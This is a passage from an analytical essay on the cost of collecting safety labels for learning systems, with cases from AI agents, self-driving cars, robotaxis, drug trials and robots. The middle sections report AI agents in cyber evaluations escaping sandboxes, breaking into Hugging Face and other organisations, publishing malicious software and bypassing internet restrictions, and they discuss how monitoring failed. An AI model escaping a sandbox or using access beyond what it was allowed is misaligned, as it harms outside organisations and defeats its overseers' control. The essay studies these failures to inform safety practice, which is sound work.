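If the labels come from a system already in public use, its users see the unsafe answers first. If users report one harmful answer in ten and the developer wants 1,000 examples, users have to receive 10,000 harmful answers. Red-teaming could supply the same number of examples without involving any users.

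However, red-teamers find only the failures they think to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks. Tests before deployment missed failures that appeared only during limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Starting with internal use kept the number of people exposed small, but some of them still had to experience the failures.

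### When a model does the labelling

A second model can do the labeling instead of people. The first model still produces the unsafe text, but people need to read only the answers they check. If they checked a tenth, as the researchers did with the annotators' batches, they would read about 1,900 of the 19,000 unsafe answers.

Dai and colleagues used a model as a judge only to evaluate the results. They gave GPT-4, a larger language model, instructions that listed the 14 categories and asked it to compare answers from different versions of their model. They turned the comparisons into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. On harmlessness, the final model gained 268 points in GPT-4's comparisons and 238 in people's, so the two kinds of judge roughly agreed. They differed more on helpfulness, where the gain was 245 points in GPT-4's comparisons and 364 in people's.

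A cost model's mistakes are harder to notice when nobody reads most of the answers. The cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. On their own test data, the first round's model was 96% accurate and the later rounds' models were about 85% accurate, perhaps because the unsafe answers had become less obvious. A labeller that is wrong about one answer in seven might repeatedly approve the same kind of unsafe answer, as the Road Runner blocker kept missing deaths in one corner of the screen.

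### When the unsafe act is an action

Some language models now work as agents that use tools, for example to edit files, browse the web or send messages. If such an agent deletes someone's files, the files are gone before anyone reads and labels the record, just as a robot has already fallen before anyone labels the fall.

Developers therefore run these agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that is meant to be cut off from everything else. Let $V$ be the number of unsafe actions, $q$ the probability that an unsafe action has effects outside the sandbox, and $h$ the average harm when it does. The expected exposure cost is then

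$$V\,q\,h .$$

A developer who provokes unsafe actions to collect labels raises $V$ deliberately and relies on $q$ being close to zero. Replacing the tools with simulated ones would lower $q$, as simulators do for robots.

Several sandboxes failed in 2026. According to the companies' reports, the agents were in evaluation or training runs, and nobody was collecting safety labels. But label collection would need similar sandboxes, and developers might also remove safeguards to provoke unsafe actions, as they did in the evaluations.

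### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' full ability to attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents trying to solve the test tasks got out of the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

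There had been earlier signs that the sandbox was not sealed. By 26 May, agents in training runs had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this around then. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, and it resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

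The internal research model behind most of the activity had also trained while the earlier gaps were open. If escaping the sandbox helped it complete its tasks, training may have reinforced that behaviour, much as extra points reinforced dying in Road Runner. A leak during training can therefore affect the agent's later behaviour as well as outside systems.

### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

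In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the intrusions. When there were signs that the targets were real, one model concluded that they were and kept going, another reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

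Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Collecting labels with RLSF took on the order of 10,000 rollouts per task. If every rollout carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one breach in 10,000 would be about 35%. But four of the six runs came from the same test, so the risk was not independent, and a misconfigured sandbox could leak repeatedly while a correctly configured one might never leak.

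OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, while Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure, since its models had false information about where they were. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix but makes little difference to an organisation whose data an agent has reached.

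### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent tasked with finding information about a person in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI also said that the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but, as with the Pong agents, the penalty alone did not prevent it.

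OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed another set of incidents, in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI said that it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

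OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have stopped the September agent. If each layer failed once in 1,000 attempts and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in a million attempts. But two safeguards failed in the September run. The network restrictions let the agent through, and the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

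## Does the exposure cost rule the method out where one mistake is too many?

Where a single mistake is unacceptable, the exposure cost rules out plain online label collection, because every unsafe example in its data is a real accident. People can still label blocked, simulated or recorded behaviour, but each of these sources rests on an assumption that no practical amount of testing can confirm with the confidence needed when a mistake could be deadly.

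### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a blocker stops all $n$ unsafe actions in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The developers can then be 95% confident that the miss rate is below $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without a death. For example, a surgeon who has cut no bile ducts in 100 operations may still have a long-run rate as high as about one in 33.

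In the Pong experiment, the person blocked 120 unsafe actions. Even if all 120 had been test cases and the blocker had stopped every one, its miss rate could have been as high as 2.5%. The trained agent proposed an unsafe action about once per 100,000 frames, or 1,000 times in 100 million frames, so up to 25 could get through. This estimate is optimistic because the 120 examples also had to train the blocker. If the researchers had set aside a fifth of them for testing, the miss rate could have been as high as about 12%, which would allow roughly 120 violations in the same 100 million frames.

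Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 unsafe examples. With an agent as careful as the trained Pong agent and 0.8 seconds per observation, the labelling time is

$$3{,}000\times 100{,}000\times 0.8 = 240{,}000{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 7.6 years, day and night. A miss rate of 0.1% would still let through one attempt in 1,000 on average. For a 95% chance of no violations at all in 1,000 attempts, the miss rate has to be about 0.005%, and demonstrating that takes some 58,000 unsafe examples and 148 years.

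A large company could pay for the 7.6 years of human labor, which is about 67,000 hours, or 33 people working full time for a year. But an overseer has to block the 3,000 unsafe actions while collecting them, and one who misses one in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of stopping them all. The overseer therefore has to be considerably more reliable than the blocker is supposed to be.

The 25 violations are a worst case, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine a zero count with what they already know, and that cautious 95% limits can backfire when people base decisions on them. If the developers initially considered every miss rate equally likely, then after 120 perfect results they would expect a miss rate of about 0.8%, or eight violations in 1,000 attempts. If they had good reason to start with an average estimate of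 one in 1,000, they would expect about one violation. A developer who treats the 2.5% limit as the estimate might reject a blocker in favour of a tired human overseer who misses 1%, even though the blocker is probably safer.

An optimistic starting guess would have been right for Pong and badly wrong for Road Runner.

### When the agent finds the gaps

The $3/n$ bound holds only if the agent's later attempts resemble the test cases. Suppose a blocker fails in one of 1,000 possible positions and the test samples them evenly, so the measured miss rate is around 0.1%. If the agent gets more reward by committing the violation, training steers it to the one position where the blocker fails, and the blocker then misses nearly every attempt, as happened in Road Runner.

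In preliminary experiments by Saunders and colleagues, agents had also found different ways past an even earlier version of the Road Runner blocker. Correcting the known errors therefore gives little information about the next gap, and testing has to start again from zero after each correction. Saunders and colleagues propose several periods of human oversight, so that the person can label the agent's behaviour as it changes. If each period needed 3,000 fresh examples from a careful agent, three periods would take about 23 years of labelling.

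An agent without such an incentive is less of a problem, but its behaviour still drifts away from the test cases as it learns. The bound is most trustworthy for a policy that no longer changes, used in the conditions where the developers tested it.

### One person as safeguard and labeller

In tests of self-driving cars, one person has often had to both prevent accidents and record what went wrong. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was running a fixed version of Uber's software and wasn't learning from labels as it drove, but its operator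 had the same two duties as a person who trains a blocker.

The operator had to watch the road, with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. After each takeover, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for an odd one. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to tag events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

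The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then did not brake for one second and did not alert the operator during that time. Uber had designed this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

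The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

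Tagging didn't distract the operator, since she hadn't touched the tablet for 19 minutes. But merging the tagging and monitoring jobs had removed the second person from the car, who might have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone. The operator had completed the route 73 times under the software's control, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. As such a system improves, the overseer has fewer labels to give and less reason to keep watching.

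A fixed miss rate doesn't describe this kind of overseer well, because an operator may catch almost everything when paying attention but catches almost nothing while watching television. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. It seldom checked the cabin videos unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number could have been much higher. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again.

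### Could cheaper mistakes have taught the same lesson?

When even one fatal accident is unacceptable, developers can try to learn from less harmful events. The Tempe crash is a useful test of that idea because much of the record is public.

Developers could label near misses and minor accidents. Before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, a pedestrian vandalised it in two, and it hit a bollard and a parked car in the other two. A cost model trained on these cases would have learned a lot about rear-end collisions and nothing about people crossing in the dark. But the operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and those encounters were the near misses that mattered, even though they ended harmlessly.

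Near misses are a good substitute for actual harm when the harm can't happen without a near miss first, as with a fall from the apple platform. In traffic, developers have to know which harmless encounters begin the way deadly ones do.

An agent could also collect labels on a closed course with stand-ins for people, such as the motorised dummies Uber used to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers. This would endanger no one, but the labels carry over to real roads only if the software treats the dummy as it would a person. Uber's software never recognised a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian, and a dummy without a bicycle would not have exposed that fault.

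Developers can also simulate the danger. After the crash, Uber simulated the scene with newer software, which detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the moment of the original impact and braked in time. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during autonomous driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. More importantly, both companies knew from the crash which scene to simulate. Saunders and colleagues note that people are especially hard to simulate because they change their behaviour in response to the machine, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

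Coding the danger by hand requires no accidents, but the programmers have to think of every hazard. Uber's design didn't account for jaywalking pedestrians, although the people in its cars met them regularly. Human labels could have filled that gap. Developers can also treat a situation as unsafe if either the code or the labels mark it as unsafe. This catches more hazards but produces more false alarms, and false alarms were the reason for the one-second delay.

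Finally, developers can collect the labels once and reuse them. A cost model trained on a simple simulated robot worked on a four-legged one, and the Pong blocker protected agents it was not trained on. Reuse assumes that the same situation is equally dangerous for the new machine. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's software, needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph. A loaded van that brakes at 5 needs about 40 metres. If a cost model trained on the car treats a 35-metre gap as safe, a van that relies on it will hit the obstacle at about 16 mph.

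### Supervised robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis provide newer figures on how much human supervision prevents, although they concern supervision in general, not label collection. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* counts nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, over roughly 500,000 miles with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of every car. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports 14 crashes from the June 2025 launch to January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries.

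Jacobs estimates that human drivers average one crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes, compared with one per 55,000 for the robotaxis. The comparison is rough because a robotaxi company has to report scrapes that many drivers would never mention to anyone.

Human intervention also caused some of the damage. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remotely driven car hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. If developers treated every human takeover as a correct example, they would label the driving in both crashes as safe.

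Tesla began offering a limited number of rides without a monitor in January 2026. Its first safety report, as summarised in *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news article, lists no injuries or airbag deployments over 5 million kilometres up to 18 October. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance.

By the rule of three, zero events are compatible with an average of up to three over that distance. The record is therefore good evidence that the cars injure people less often than Tesla's human benchmark, but weak evidence about airbag crashes, where the comparison is three against four. It is almost no evidence about deaths, because American roads see roughly one death per 80 million miles and the cars had driven only about 3.1 million. A fleet that killed someone every million miles would be about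 80 times as deadly as human drivers and would still have a 4% chance of driving that far without a death. To show a death rate below the human rate, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo, Tesla's largest American competitor, had driven more than 271 million miles by June 2026, according to Infobae's *En video* (2026).

The bound also depends on which miles are counted. Tesla's figure leaves out miles with safety monitors and miles by test cars, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with the help of AI. Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight reported crashes in August and September 2026. According to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, four happened in the robotaxi service at 5 mph or less, without injuries. The other four involved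 cars with a test driver. One of those crashes happened at 53 mph on a highway, and two caused minor injuries. The clean record comes mostly from slow streets in a small area, so the bound from it applies there and not on highways.

### Medicine

Many medical harms are permanent and can't be stopped at the last moment. A doctor can't take back a dose the patient has swallowed, and the damage may not appear for weeks. Researchers commonly use hospital records to train treatment policies, for example for sepsis in intensive care. Labelling these records adds no harm, but like any careful log, they contain few examples of dangerous treatment, because doctors rarely give a dose they consider dangerous.

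Clinical trials are closer to online label collection because, as in the robot's training loop, each label requires exposure to possible harm. In a common design for first trials of cancer drugs, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three receive a higher one. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of them has a severe reaction. If two or more patients react severely at any dose, the researchers stop raising it.

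Each dose increase rests on little evidence. When three patients tolerate a dose, the true rate of severe reactions could still be as high as 63% (exact 95% upper limit). If a dose causes severe reactions in 30% of patients, the trial has about a 49% chance of moving to a higher one. Doctors accept this because the patients have agreed to the risk, the trial begins at a dose expected to be safe, and staff can treat many of the reactions. A system that learned doses by online labelling would need the same safeguards for far more patients, since reinforcement learning typically takes thousands of attempts.

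The software can more safely recommend a dose for a doctor to approve or reject before the patient receives anything. Each rejection provides a label without a violation, and the doctor usually has minutes to think rather than a driver's second or two. This works only if the doctor knows the right answer and keeps checking. After 500 sensible recommendations, a doctor may stop reading them closely, much as the operator in Tempe was not watching the road closely.

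### Robots that can afford to fail

A robot that sorts plastic cups in a fenced-off area can collect its safety labels by dropping cups. Even then, the total cost depends on how much each violation costs. The point robot that circled inside a boundary would have taken an estimated 95,000 unsafe steps in training, which would cost $950 at one cent each and $950,000 at ten dollars each.

Supervision can be worth paying for even when each collision does little damage. In the driving simulator of Li, Peng and Zhou, about 50 minutes of a person's time avoided about 1,800 collisions, compared with the safest unsupervised method. If the person earned $30 an hour, avoiding each collision would cost about a cent and a half. Real robots are slower and their operators make different mistakes, but this cost is low enough that supervision would probably pay for itself on most robots that can damage themselves.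 The 30 collisions that still happened with supervision would cost $3,000 at $100 each, which a laboratory can budget for.

When a miss would break nothing more than a plastic cup, a developer can also test the blocker quickly by making the robot act unsafely on purpose. A robot that needs 20 seconds per attempt can try 3,000 unsafe grips in about 17 hours, and if the blocker stops them all, its miss rate is probably below 0.1%. Establishing the same bound took 7.6 years in the Pong calculation because the agent was careful and the person had to wait for its mistakes.

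A robot arm that can drop 3,000 cups during training may not be allowed to touch a person's hand even once. When a person is within its reach, its developers therefore have to treat the two kinds of violation separately and collect labels for them in different ways.

### Which labels remain usable

The table sorts harms by whether people can undo them, whether an overseer could prevent them at the last moment, and whether a simulator can reproduce them well. The last column lists sources that can be used without the agent causing permanent harm.

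| Example | Reversible? | Avoidable at the last moment? | Simulable? | Usable sources of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot rolls into a padded wall | Yes | Yes | Yes | All, including online labels |
| A car brakes so jerkily that passengers feel unwell | Yes | Yes | No | Online labels, takeovers, recordings |
| A robot drops a plastic cup | Yes | No | Yes | Online labels, simulation, recordings |
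| A drug causes brief nausea | Yes | No | No | Online labels with consent, patient records |
| A car drifts towards a concrete barrier | No | Yes | Yes | Blocking, takeovers, simulation, recordings |
| A car approaches a person who may step into the road | No | Yes | No | Blocking, takeovers, recorded near misses |
| A robot drops a porcelain cup | No | No | Yes | Simulation, plastic cups as stand-ins |
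| A drug causes permanent organ damage | No | No | No | Patient records, expert judgement before the dose |

In the last row, the only labels left describe what other people did or what an expert expects, so an agent can safely do little beyond existing practice. A hand-coded cost function has the same limit there, because whoever writes it must also know the danger in advance.

Developers can sometimes make a harm preventable or less severe by changing the task. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, which gives the operator a chance to prevent collisions that would be unavoidable at the higher speed. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, in front of a Waymo car. No overseer could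 have stopped the car in time, but it was going only about 17 mph and, according to Waymo, had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, who had minor injuries.
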